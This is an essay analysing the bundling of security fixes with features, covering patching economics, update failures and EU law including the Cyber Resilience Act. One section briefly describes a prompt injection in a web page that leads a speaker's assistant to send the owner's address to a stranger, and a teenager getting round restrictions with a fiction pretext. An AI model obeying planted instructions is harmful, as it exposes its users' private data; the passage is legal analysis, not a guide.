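The audit office found that most of the infected NHS machines ran unpatched copies of Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Microsoft had included the patch in both its monthly rollup and its security-only package for Windows 7. WannaCry is a strong argument for installing fixes promptly, but a weak one against bundling, because hospitals could get the fix separately and many still didn't install it.

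### Why people leave the risk to others

The economists Terrence August and Tunay Tunca analysed the problem in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006). In their model each user decides whether to patch, and patching costs time or money. Every unpatched computer makes an attack more dangerous for the other unpatched ones. In simplified form, a user patches if

p × u × L > k,

where p is the chance that somebody launches an attack, u is the share of users who haven't patched, L is what the user would lose and k is the cost of patching.

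Suppose p is one half, L is $100 and the cost of patching, k, is $10. Patching then pays only while more than 20% of users are unpatched, since 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 = $10. Once 80% have patched, the rest are fairly safe and have no selfish reason to patch, so in this model, some users always stay unpatched. If the cost of patching falls to $2, patching pays until only 4% are unpatched. Real users don't know these numbers, but they may well reason that everyone else is patching.

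August and Tunca compared four policies: letting users decide whether to patch, making patching mandatory, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing use of the software. For software that people buy, a rebate worked best for both society and the vendor's profits when the security risk and the cost of patching were both high. If either was low, it was better to let users decide.

In an earlier version of the work, Tunca (2004) concluded that mandatory patching was unhelpful and generally reduced the vendor's profits. A mandate puts the burden of patching on everyone, including people who get so little from the software that they would rather stop using it than patch.

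That result depends on what patching cost in the early 2000s. Tunca told Government Technology that users spent time fixing problems after a patch, or money on technicians to install it. An over-the-air update to a speaker needs neither, so the case against a mandate is weaker today. Bundling raises the cost again, though, and in a way the model didn't consider. August and Tunca treated the cost of patching as a fact about the software. When a maker adds advertisements to a fix, it creates most of the cost itself, and it could remove that cost without paying anyone a rebate. (A maker could also charge people who don't patch, the idea in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*.)

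### A worked example

Let b be what an owner gains from a security fix, c the nuisance of installing it along with everything bundled with it, and e the external harm the fix prevents, meaning harm to people other than the owner. A self-interested owner installs the update if b > c, while society gains if b + e > c. When c is larger than b but smaller than b + e, the owner sensibly refuses an update that would have done more good than harm.

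One rough guide to b is a study, described by Labroots, in which 180 people chose between two discounts on a smart speaker. They favoured $15 off a speaker with automatic security updates over $35 off one with none, so the updates were worth at least $20 to them over the speaker's life, and a single fix must be worth less than all the updates together.

In this example, 100 people own the invented speaker, and all dollar amounts are invented too. Change A, the security fix, is worth $6 to each owner and prevents $10 of harm to other people for each speaker. Installing it by itself costs each owner $1 in inconvenience. The maker bundles it with change D, the sponsored answers, which 50 owners barely mind, 30 dislike and 20 detest.

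| Owners | c with advertisements | Do they install the bundle? | Net gain to society if they do | Net gain from the fix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who barely mind | $3 | Yes, since $6 > $3 | $13 each | $15 each |
| 30 who dislike them | $9 | No | $7 each | $15 each |
| 20 who detest them | $26 | No | –$10 each | $15 each |

If owners can choose, 50 speakers get the fix and the total gain is 50 × $13 = $650. If the maker forces the bundle on everyone, all 100 speakers get the fix, but the total gain is only $650 + $210 − $200 = $660. Protecting the other 50 speakers is worth $800, but the nuisance costs their owners $790. If the maker releases the fix separately, all 100 owners install it, because $6 > $1, and the total gain is $1,500.

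Offering the fix separately is still better after counting the money that advertisements earn, which may keep the speaker's price down. If advertisements bring in $4 per speaker, the forced bundle is worth $1,060 in total, compared with $1,500 when the fix is separate. The maker could then pay the 50 tolerant owners $3 each to accept the advertisements, which cause each of them $2 of annoyance. The maker would keep $1 on each of those speakers, and the total would rise to $1,600.

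### Compulsory fixes and separate fixes

Both remedies have weaknesses that don't show up in the table. Its totals are correct only if all 100 owners know what the fix is worth. Suppose instead that 31 of them think nobody would bother to attack their speaker, like the 31% in the survey by Haney and colleagues. They put b at zero and refuse even the separate fix, because to them it isn't worth $1 of bother. The total drops from $1,500 to 69 × $15 = $1,035. Unbundling can't recover the difference, so there is a case for making the fix compulsory when a flaw endangers other people.

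The argument supports compelling owners to install the security fix, but not the other changes bundled with it. If the whole bundle is compulsory, the maker also has less reason to keep its advertisements tolerable, because owners cannot refuse them. The case for compulsion weakens further when e is small. If a flaw can harm only the owner, and the owner understands it, compulsion protects nobody else. Owners who disconnect the product from the internet also protect other people from the flaw. Some LG owners may have protected others this way without intending to.

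A compulsory fix can also cost its owner a good deal without any bundling, as Google's battery limit on the Pixel 4a did.

Forcing updates on owners may become less effective over time if they have had bad experiences with earlier ones. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024), a review of earlier research, links refusals to past surprises such as changed interfaces and forced restarts. An owner who can't decline a television update can still disconnect the television or buy a different brand next time. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) lists forced updates among the punitive measures organisations use on their staff and concludes that they have drawbacks as well as advantages.

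When Vaniea and colleagues proposed separate security fixes, they pointed out that all updates look the same to most people. If owners can't tell a security fix from a redesign, they will keep refusing both, even when the maker separates them. *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices* (2021) suggests calling updates for household products "maintenance", because the 91 people in its survey didn't expect maintenance updates to change anything they could see. That could work well for change A, but it would be a bad name for a package that also contained D. After only a few such packages, owners would learn to distrust the word.

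A maker could combine the two remedies by installing security fixes automatically and asking before installing anything else. Most owners would then get the fixes without doing anything, including those who forget to update and those who think nobody would attack them. Whether the maker should let the few who object turn the fixes off depends on how much harm their products could do to others. The case for making fixes mandatory is stronger when a flaw could let attackers add a speaker to a botnet than when it would expose only the owner's playlists.

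### When an automatic update fails

An automatic update can itself cause widespread damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The file made the computers crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Many of the computers couldn't start up to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

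That is many times the number of computers WannaCry infected. Separating fixes from features wouldn't have helped either, because the file contained only new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike let customers stay a version or two behind on the main Falcon program, and some did so as a precaution, but it sent these smaller files to everybody at once.

Aisuru's operators exploited automatic updating more directly. In April 2025, according to the Chinese security firm XLab, they broke into a server that supplied firmware for Totolink routers and used it to infect routers that checked for updates. An owner who never updated would have avoided that attack.

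The usual answer to the CrowdStrike failure is to keep updates automatic but release them in stages, which seems right for accidental faults because they show up quickly. CrowdStrike sent an untried file to every customer at once, and 8.5 million computers crashed. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited a few hours, the crashes would have hit roughly 85,000. It has since introduced staged releases for these files and let customers control when they receive them. Staging seems less likely to stop an attack like the one on Totolink's server, because an infected router may keep working normally and give nobody a reason to stop the release.

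Owners can also protect themselves by waiting. At a meeting of software security specialists described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a participant mentioned tools that hold back each new release for between a day and several weeks, giving the vendor time to correct a bad one. This works for a cautious minority because other people install the release first and run into its faults, but if everyone waited a week, many faults would surface a week later.

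Delaying a security fix is riskier than delaying other updates. Wash and colleagues cite research showing that attacks using a previously secret flaw increased between twofold and 100,000-fold after the flaw became public. The maker of the invented speaker might reasonably send change A to 1% of homes on Monday and to the rest by Wednesday. It could let an owner choose the hour of the restart or postpone it for a day or two without leaving the speaker open to attack for months. The owner could put off the sponsored answers indefinitely without that risk.

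## The EU Cyber Resilience Act's rule on separate security updates

From 11 December 2027, makers who sell connected products in the EU will generally have to install security fixes automatically unless the owner objects. Where technically feasible, they will also have to deliver those fixes without new features. Both duties come from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Act covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, including smart speakers, baby monitors and operating systems. It excludes cars, which have their own EU rules, so it would not have helped the Tesla owners who lost range after an update.

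### What makers must separate

Annex I, Part II, point 2 of the Act requires makers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and says that "where technically feasible, new security updates shall be provided separately from functionality updates". Recital 57, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons. Separate updates make it easier to see how a maker handles vulnerabilities, and owners don't have to install new functions just to get the latest fixes.

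The European Commission's 2022 proposal required prompt security updates but did not require makers to separate them. That requirement was added while Parliament and the member states were working out the final text. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023) listed the "insufficient and inconsistent provision of security updates" among the problems the law had to solve, and the final Act repeats the phrase.

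Article 3 of the Act defines 51 terms, but not "security update", "functionality update" or "technically feasible". The most detailed explanation is in the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a non-binding staff document that discusses three cases.

In the first, a smart home device doesn't properly check certificates, the digital credentials that servers use to prove their identity. An attacker can therefore intercept traffic between the device and the server. Correcting the check is enough to fix this, so the maker should send out that correction without any new features.

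The second case is a PDF reader whose parser, the part that interprets files, has a flaw similar to the one in the invented speaker's network code. The fix is a new parser with stricter checks that will reject some files that used to open. The maker may deliver the fix and the changed behaviour together, because it can't provide one without the other.

The third is a product that offers the same feature through several interfaces, such as a website and a phone app, one of which has a vulnerability. The maker may decide that it has to switch that interface off. Owners lose a function, but removing it fixes the vulnerability.

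In each case the answer depends on whether the fix needs the other change, not on the cost of keeping them apart. A maker could still try to argue that a second update track is too expensive to be feasible. A company would struggle to defend that argument if it already supplied fix-only packages to its business customers, as Microsoft did with Windows 7.

Makers could most easily abuse the third case. Sony could have described Linux on the PlayStation 3 as a vulnerable interface that it had to disable. Under the Act, it would at least have had to point to an actual vulnerability, which it didn't do in 2010, and send owners an advisory message about the update.

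Applied to the four changes in the speaker's release, the rule would probably work like this:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A, as a five-line length check | A security update, which the maker must offer without C or D |
| A, if the flaw required a new sign-in system | A security update that may include the new sign-in system, but still not C or D |
| B, safer answers about medicine | Probably not a security update, unless an attacker can cause the dangerous answers |
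| C, the new voice and manner | A functionality update |
| D, sponsored answers | Presumably a functionality update, since the Act has no category for commercial changes |

The rule governs how A reaches the speaker and doesn't give the owner a right to refuse D. The maker could send A alone on Monday and install D on every speaker on Tuesday. That would satisfy the rule's wording and arguably its purpose, since nobody had to accept D to get A. An owner who objects to Tuesday's update would have to rely on consumer contract law.

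### Automatic fixes that owners can turn off

The Act makes automatic installation the default for security updates wherever it suits the product. Under Annex I, Part I, point 2(c), makers must also notify owners of available updates, let them postpone updates temporarily and give them a clear, easy way to opt out of automatic installation. Under Recital 56, owners should also be able to approve the download and installation as a final step. The recital exempts products for which people wouldn't expect automatic updates, such as equipment in a factory where an unplanned restart could interrupt production.

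An owner in the EU will therefore be able to turn off automatic fixes even for a flaw that could add the speaker to a botnet. That is more freedom than would be justified if harm to others were the only concern. The lawmakers are relying on most people to keep the default, which the Windows XP figures suggest is reasonable.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the maker is not responsible under the Act if an owner opts out and never installs a fix. The FAQ doesn't cover owners who opted out because earlier updates had brought advertisements. A maker that bundled those advertisements with fixes could still have broken the separation rule. Other laws govern its liability for damage.

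Security updates must be free, except where a maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Makers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as they expect people to use the product if that is shorter. Recital 60's example of a shorter period is a contact-tracing app that is useful only during a pandemic. Routers and operating systems should normally get more than five years. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

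Each security update must also remain available for ten years after its release or until support ends, whichever is later. This would help somebody who resets an old speaker and needs to reinstall its past fixes. It doesn't give users a right to return to an older version, because Article 13(11) allows makers to keep public archives of old versions but doesn't require them to. Google could still take down old software for a phone like the Pixel 4a.

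### The exemption for older versions

Article 13(10) lets a maker that has released "substantially modified" versions of its software fix vulnerabilities only in the newest one, provided that users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt the hardware or software they use it with. The exemption covers all of point 2 of Annex I, Part II, so the maker doesn't have to fix older versions or keep their security updates separate.

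Suppose the speaker runs version 11, and version 12, which adds sponsored answers, is due in April. If the maker learns of a flaw in March, it has to fix version 11 without waiting for version 12. If it learns of another flaw in May, and version 12 counts as substantially modified, it is allowed to fix only version 12. Even if the maker releases the May fix as a separate update, it won't help an owner who stayed on version 11 to avoid the sponsored answers.

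This brings back much of the bundling. The separation rule protects owners who want to delay a new version, but those who want to refuse it permanently may eventually have to accept it or go without security fixes, as they do now.

A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the maker assessed it. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, gives the example of an app that organises a person's emails and documents. An update makes it build behavioural profiles from them and automatically choose what to show or hide. This is a substantial modification, so the maker has to assess the new version's security again. But the modification also allows the maker to stop providing security fixes for the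 version without profiling, as long as the upgrade is free, so a drastic change can make it easier to abandon people who preferred the old version.

Sponsored answers could count as either a minor or a substantial change. If the speaker only reads out a paid sentence, the maker could probably call the change minor. If the speaker profiles the household from its questions and sends the results to advertisers, the new data flows would make the change look substantial.

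Under Recital 40, makers should be able to provide minor security or functionality updates only for the latest version or sub-version of a product. An owner who declined a small change, such as the new voice, could then lose later fixes too. But recitals help courts interpret a law and cannot create an exemption that its articles lack. Article 13(10) mentions only substantially modified versions, so an owner could argue that the maker must keep fixing the version with the old voice. If that argument succeeds, the Act will, strangely, protect people better against a new voice than against a new system of profiling.

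#### How the exemption would treat Apple, Microsoft and HP

Apple's treatment of iOS 18 would fit the exemption closely. Moving to iOS 26 cost nothing and didn't require a new phone, so an iPhone 15 owner who disliked the redesign would probably have no claim to iOS 18 fixes, provided iOS 26 counted as substantially modified. Where a phone can't run the newest version, recital 40 requires fixes for the latest version it can run. Apple already provided such fixes for the iPhone XS and XR.

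The rule more clearly favors the owner in a case like Windows 10. Recital 40 describes a free upgrade as one that doesn't require, for instance, a faster processor or more memory, and hundreds of millions of PCs lack the hardware for Windows 11. A maker in Microsoft's position could not use the exemption for those PCs or charge $30 for their security fixes during the support period.

The Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, explains what counts as an additional cost. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an analysis by the German security company SCHUTZWERK, new hardware and fundamental changes to the owner's setup count, but ordinary testing and configuration do not. An HP printer owner whose non-HP toner cartridges stop working after an upgrade could argue that having to buy new ones is also an additional cost.

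That argument is harder to make about advertisements or data collection, because they cost no money and don't require anything else to change. Recital 15 gives an owner some support, since it treats demanding personal data beyond what security or compatibility requires as a possible sign that free software is really a commercial product. If data can count as payment there, an upgrade that collects much more of it is perhaps not "free of charge". But recital 15 deals with which software the Act covers, so a court might well reject the comparison.

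Some exemption is reasonable, because it spares makers from maintaining many old versions. But lawmakers could have reduced that burden without linking fixes to unwanted features. For example, they could have let makers stop updating old versions only if the newest one allowed owners to turn off its advertisements and new data collection.

#### Large changes labelled as security updates

A maker might also try to avoid a new assessment by calling a large change a security update. The European Commission's draft describes a program that encrypts files on the owner's computer. After finding a vulnerability, the maker removes this function and requires owners to upload their files to its servers for encryption. Under the draft, this counts as a substantial modification despite its security purpose, because the program no longer does what people obtained it for.

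The final guidance keeps the principle, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A security update can be a substantial modification if it introduces unforeseen risks, for example by materially altering where data goes. Ordinary security fixes generally are not, so makers can usually release them without a new assessment that could delay the patch. DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a position paper from a technology trade association, had asked for guidance to make the Act's more complex provisions workable. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomed the final guidance partly because it made "disproportionate compliance burdens" on routine fixes less likely.

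Another part of the guidance could discourage makers from offering owners a choice. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that variants of a software product with different components or enabled functions count as distinct products. A maker that sells one edition with sponsored answers and another without might therefore have to document both. The extra work should be modest, because makers may reuse risk assessments across similar products.

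### When a behaviour fix is a security update

The separation rule covers only fixes for vulnerabilities. Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". Whether the rule covers a fix for an AI assistant's harmful answer therefore depends more on what caused the answer than on the harm.

Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a web page. The owner asks the speaker to summarise the page, and the assistant follows the hidden instruction and sends the owner's home address to a stranger. This appears to be a vulnerability because an outsider has exploited a weakness, even though the ordinary code worked as intended. A change that stops the attack would be a security update, and the maker would have to provide it separately if possible.

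Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the assistant recommends twice the safe dose. The mistake could be far more dangerous than a leaked address, but it involves no attack. It therefore doesn't seem to be a vulnerability, so change B would not be a security update.

The parent's question could arguably count as a "cyber threat", because the Act's definition, taken from a 2019 EU law, includes circumstances and events that could harm a system's users as well as deliberate actions. But it is a stretch to say that an innocent question "exploits" a flaw, and the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an "adversary" could use in practice. Recital 50 also acknowledges that connected products can pose safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity and leaves these to other laws. Where no more specific law applies, the General Product Safety Regulation does.

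A third case is harder to classify. A teenager gets the family speaker to explain how to make fireworks by claiming the question is for a novel. The teenager deliberately gets around the assistant's restrictions, as an attacker would, but is using the family's own speaker and isn't breaking into anything. Article 3(42) treats a vulnerability as "actively exploited" only when a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. That condition can't be met if the speaker's owner is the one who gets around the restrictions, but the weakness might still count as a vulnerability because a stranger could use it too.

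Under these distinctions, if B is not a security update, the speaker's maker may bundle the safer medicine answers with the sponsored ones, and the separation rule does not help a parent who wants only the safer answers. If B counts as a functionality update, the maker must keep it separate from A, so a household could install the security fix and miss the safety fix. The EU's rules for phones and tablets avoid this problem with a separate category for corrective updates.

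Recital 51 confirms that lawmakers had attacks on AI models in mind. It requires makers of products that are also high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act to consider attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how the system behaves. It names data poisoning, which plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make the model produce errors. A household speaker would not normally be a high-risk system, but the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability applies to every product the Act covers. It would therefore be hard to explain why the same attack exploits a vulnerability in a high-risk system but not in a speaker.

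Even when a behaviour fix is a security update, the maker may not have to separate it from other changes. If retraining is the only way to make the model ignore hidden instructions, and it also changes the assistant's manner, the PDF reader example suggests that the maker may deliver both changes together. The maker would presumably have to show that a simpler remedy, such as a filter, would not work.

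### Models that run in a data centre

The Act covers a model in a data centre only if the model counts as part of the product under the test for "remote data processing" in Article 3(2) and Recitals 11 and 12. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the maker must have developed the software or had it developed under the maker's responsibility.

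A speaker maker that trains its own model would very likely meet all three conditions, since the speaker can't answer questions without the model. SCHUTZWERK points out that a maker's own software can qualify even when it runs on another company's infrastructure, and that the function it supports needn't be the product's main one.

The result changes if the maker rents the model itself from an AI company. Recital 12 excludes cloud services that somebody else designed and developed outside the maker's responsibility. The maker's own server program, which adds the system prompt and passes the question to the model, probably still counts as part of the speaker, but the model may not. The maker still has to check that such outside services don't undermine the product's security, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by the consultancy Thomas Murray. A model adapted for one maker would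 be a borderline case, because the maker might share responsibility for its development.

Two speakers could therefore give identical answers even though the Act covers only one speaker's model. The Copilot tile on LG's televisions would be easier to classify. Microsoft developed the service behind it, so that service was probably never part of LG's product.

The separation rule does little for owners when changes are made on servers, because recital 57 is about what owners have to install. It is unclear what "separately" would mean for an owner who can decline neither the fix nor the other change.

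Specialists also disagree about whether the servers that deliver updates are part of the product. Orrick reads the guidance as treating them as internal systems outside it, whereas SCHUTZWERK would include an over-the-air update service that the maker runs. The practical difference may be small, because Annex I separately requires makers to distribute updates securely. Under either reading, a break-in like the one at Totolink would raise questions about whether the maker had met that requirement.

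### Enforcement, dates and older products

Each member state's market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, will enforce the Act. They can demand a maker's technical documentation and order it to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Companies that break the essential requirements, which include the separation rule, can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the IT company noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could in theory be fined €2.5 billion, though authorities must take a company's size into account. From 11 December 2027, consumer organisations will also be able to bring collective actions, which may matter more for bundling, since few owners would sue over one unwanted update.

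The Act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of them and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. These reports should help authorities notice when a maker is slow to fix a flaw, but the reporting rules don't require the maker to release the fix separately from other changes.

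The July guidance is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects authorities to consult it for a consistent reading (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Technical standards may have more practical influence on the separation rule, because a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. According to noze, the first standards were due in the third quarter of 2026 and more are due by 30 October 2027. A useful standard would specify when a maker can claim that separating a fix isn't feasible, and whether a fix-only package still counts as separate if earlier feature updates must be installed first.

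Most products now in people's homes will not benefit from the rule. Apart from its reporting requirements, the Act applies to a product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies it after that date. The draft guidance would have required a product modified this way to comply with the Act in full. According to Orrick, the final version doesn't require the entire product to comply.

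For hardware, the date applies to each unit, not to the model. If a maker supplied one speaker to a shop in November 2027 and an identical one in January 2028, it would have to offer separate security fixes for the second speaker, but not necessarily for the first.

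## Refusing a change under consumer and liability law

An owner of the hypothetical speaker who wants to refuse the sponsored answers themselves must rely on broader laws than the Cyber Resilience Act. Several of these laws let owners leave a contract or claim some money back, but very few let them keep the product as it was and still receive fixes.

### Changes to apps and subscriptions

Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, is the EU rule that deals most directly with changes after purchase. It applies to digital content and services that a company supplies over a period of time, such as streaming, cloud storage or a paid app. The company has to keep the service "in conformity", meaning it must match the contract and have the qualities people can reasonably expect. The company may make changes beyond what conformity requires only if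 the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the customer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly.

If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must also give notice reasonably in advance, in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later, so the company can't use up the 30 days by announcing the change early.

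The preamble to the European Union's directive gives examples of valid reasons for a change, including a new technical environment, a larger number of users and "other important operational reasons". A company adding advertisements would have to argue that its need for revenue is an operational reason, which stretches the phrase. Customers who leave get back what they prepaid for the remaining period, so somebody who paid €90 for a year and left after four months would get €60.

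The only exception to the right to leave is when the company lets the customer keep the service without the change, at no additional cost and still in conformity. Since security is part of conformity, the company can't rely on this exception and then stop releasing security fixes for the old version. In effect, Article 19 describes a fix-only track like the one Microsoft once ran for Windows 7, but the company decides whether to offer it. If few customers object to a change, letting them leave will usually be cheaper than maintaining a second version.

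#### Advertisements on Prime Video

A German case shows how a court may treat a commercial change to a service people already pay for. In February 2024, after announcing the change by email, Amazon began showing advertisements on its streaming service, Prime Video, and charging German subscribers €2.99 a month to avoid them. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Amazon.

In December 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for the federation. The court held that Amazon had no right to make the change unilaterally and that the email misled subscribers by suggesting otherwise. Amazon could still appeal. A consumer association in Saxony brought a separate collective action to recover money for subscribers.

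Amazon let people keep the old service for an extra €2.99 a month. That adds €35.88 a year, or about 40%, to the €89.90 annual price of Prime. Such an offer would not satisfy the exception in Article 19, because the unchanged version has to be available at no extra cost.

The ruling should make other companies more careful about adding advertisements to subscriptions. But it came 22 months after the advertisements began, and in the meantime subscribers who disliked them had to watch them, pay more or cancel. It also concerned an ongoing service from Amazon, whereas the owner of a speaker has bought an object.

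### Devices with built-in software

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive doesn't apply to most software that comes with a device. The directive excludes software and online services that are part of the sale and that the device needs to perform its functions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), the Sale of Goods Directive, covers them instead. If it is unclear whether the software was part of the sale, the law presumes that it was.

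The invented speaker's firmware clearly meets this test. The assistant almost certainly does too, even though the model runs in a data centre, because people buy a smart speaker to get answers from it. A music subscription the owner takes out later is a separate contract, so the Digital Content Directive, including Article 19, would apply to it.

The Sale of Goods Directive has no counterpart to Article 19. A subscriber to a music service can leave if the service gets worse, but someone who bought a speaker to play that music has no specific right to reject a change to the speaker. This is odd because the speaker's owner has usually paid more up front and can't easily switch.

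#### Updates the owner doesn't install

Article 7 of the Sale of Goods Directive requires the seller to make sure owners hear about and receive the updates needed to keep the product in conformity, including security updates. If the software is supplied once, with the product, this duty lasts as long as an owner can reasonably expect. If the contract provides for continuous supply, as with an assistant that runs on servers, the duty lasts at least two years from delivery.

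Owners can choose whether to install updates. If an owner doesn't install a necessary update within a reasonable time, the seller isn't liable for a fault caused solely by the missing update, as long as the seller announced it and explained the consequences of not installing it. The seller is still liable if poor installation instructions caused the problem.

The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) argued during the negotiations that sellers should be liable only for making updates available, since they can't control whether consumers install them. Lawmakers largely accepted this but added the duty to warn. The word "solely" also protects owners. If a speaker overheats because its power supply is badly designed, the seller can't avoid liability on the grounds that the owner skipped an unrelated patch.

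Article 7 does not address an owner who refused an update because of what else was in the package. The seller would argue that it supplied the fix and gave the warning. The owner could reply that the seller's defence covers only updates "necessary" for conformity, and that sponsored answers are not. The owner's argument will be stronger from December 2027, when EU law requires makers to keep security updates separate where they can. Until a court decides the point, an owner who refuses a bundle risks losing a claim against the seller.

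#### Updates that make the product worse

Owners have a better claim when an update takes something away. If an update supplied under the sales contract puts the product out of conformity, the seller has to fix the problem. The owner can ask first for repair or replacement, then for a price reduction. If the problem is more than minor, the owner can instead return the product for a refund. The seller has to prove that a problem is minor.

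These remedies suit broken hardware better than unwanted software. A replacement speaker would download the same update. A repair would have to restore the old behaviour, which only the maker can do, but the owner's claim is against the shop. That leaves the price reduction, which must be proportionate to the lost value. If sponsored answers made an €80 speaker worth 15% less, the owner would get €12 back but would still hear the sponsored answers.

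The owner would also have to show that the advertisements made the speaker non-conforming. That is easy if the maker marketed the speaker as ad-free. Otherwise, much depends on what is normal for similar products and what buyers can reasonably expect, and this standard can decline over time. Sponsored answers would be abnormal when the first maker adds them, but if five other makers follow, someone who buys a speaker next year will find it harder to argue that they expected none.

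A maker can't override these rights with a later pop-up. Under Article 7, a buyer can accept a product below the normal standard only by agreeing expressly and separately at the time of sale, so pressing "agree" on a television two years later is not enough.

### A television's declared performance

EU ecodesign law, which sets minimum environmental standards for products, goes further in protecting people who refuse an update. Under Article 6 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2021* (2019), a software update to a television, monitor or other display must not worsen the device's energy consumption or other declared parameters unless the user explicitly consents beforehand. The article also states that "[n]o performance change shall occur as a result of rejecting the update." The rules for dishwashers and washing machines use nearly the same words and add water consumption.

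If a maker declares that a television uses 80 watts, and an update with a new picture mode would raise this to 95 watts in the same test, the maker must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, the television must stay at 80 watts, and the maker may not dim the picture or slow the menus in response. Even with the owner's consent, an update may not make the television fall short of the ecodesign standards it had to meet.

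This is the closest existing model of refusal without penalty. The maker's declaration establishes what the owner bought, and anyone can repeat the original test to see whether the television has changed, so the owner doesn't have to prove what a reasonable buyer would have expected. The owner also doesn't have to return the television or sue for a small refund, because the remedy is that the product stays as it was.

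The consent rule's main weakness is that it protects only declared parameters. These are mostly technical measurements such as power use, and makers don't normally declare how many advertisements the home screen will show. LG's Copilot tile would not have triggered the rule unless it had raised the television's power consumption or worsened another declared figure.

The sentence about rejecting updates isn't expressly limited to declared parameters, so it might protect more than those. A television that stopped showing its menu because the owner declined an update would seem to break the rule. But if a streaming company drops support for old software, the television's maker could argue that the streaming company caused the loss.

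Article 6 also doesn't entitle owners to later security fixes if they refuse an update. It forbids the manufacturer from making the television worse, but a television that gets no more patches still performs as it did before. To cover bundling, lawmakers would have to guarantee continued security fixes to owners who refuse an update. They could also require manufacturers to declare at sale whether a product will show advertisements and what data it will collect.

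The consent requirement has no exception for safety. If a television's backlight could overheat and the only software fix was to dim it, the maker would apparently need consent to worsen the declared brightness. Most owners would agree if they knew about the danger, but neighbours in the same building would have no say. An extended rule would need an exception for dangers to other people, with compensation for the owner's loss, like the battery replacement Google offered with its Pixel update.

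The industry group DIGITALEUROPE called it "a critical societal priority" to get people to adopt operating system updates, because attacks spread between connected products. It made this argument in its *Technical annex on operating system update requirements in proposed Lot X Regulation* (2021), while the Commission was preparing its rules for phones. That concern applies when people refuse security updates, but not when they refuse a new picture mode or shopping feature.

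### Consent to data collection

When an update adds data collection, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may give the owner a stronger position than contract law. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of several, and it counts only if it is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether a company made a contract or service conditional on consent to data use that isn't needed to provide it. The regulation's preamble adds that people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent "without detriment", and losing security fixes is a serious detriment. If the speaker's maker released a patch only to owners who let it build advertising profiles from their questions, it would be very hard to call their consent free.

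The invalid consent would also affect owners who pressed "agree". The maker would have to stop using their data unless it had another legal basis.

In a July 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that users must be free to refuse data use that a contract doesn't require, without giving up the whole service. The company should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That phrase leaves room for paid versions of social networks. A fee would be harder to justify for a speaker its owner has already paid for, and under the Cyber Resilience Act the security fixes will have to be free.

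Makers don't need consent for all data processing. A speaker has to process a recording to answer a question, so the maker can rely on its contract with the owner. It can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests", such as detecting attacks, if these outweigh the owner's. Much of what Sonos called functional data in 2017, before the GDPR applied, might be covered by one of these grounds today. The consent test is therefore more useful to owners who object to advertising and profiling than to those who object to ordinary error reports.

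Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a company to get consent before it reads or stores information on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. Lawmakers spent years on a replacement that would have covered updates directly. In the drafts of both Parliament and the member states, a maker could install a security update without consent only if the update did not change the owner's privacy settings, the maker announced it in advance, and the owner could postpone it or turn off automatic installation. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

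### Pressure and missing information

The EU also prohibits unfair commercial practices, including misleading omissions and aggressive pressure, both before and after a sale. In 2018, Italy's competition authority applied these rules to software updates. It fined Apple €10 million and Samsung €5 million, tiny sums for companies of that size, over updates that slowed down older phones. Both companies had pressed owners to install the updates without explaining the likely effects. Neither had given owners an effective way to return to the earlier software, and the authority treated this as part of the offence.

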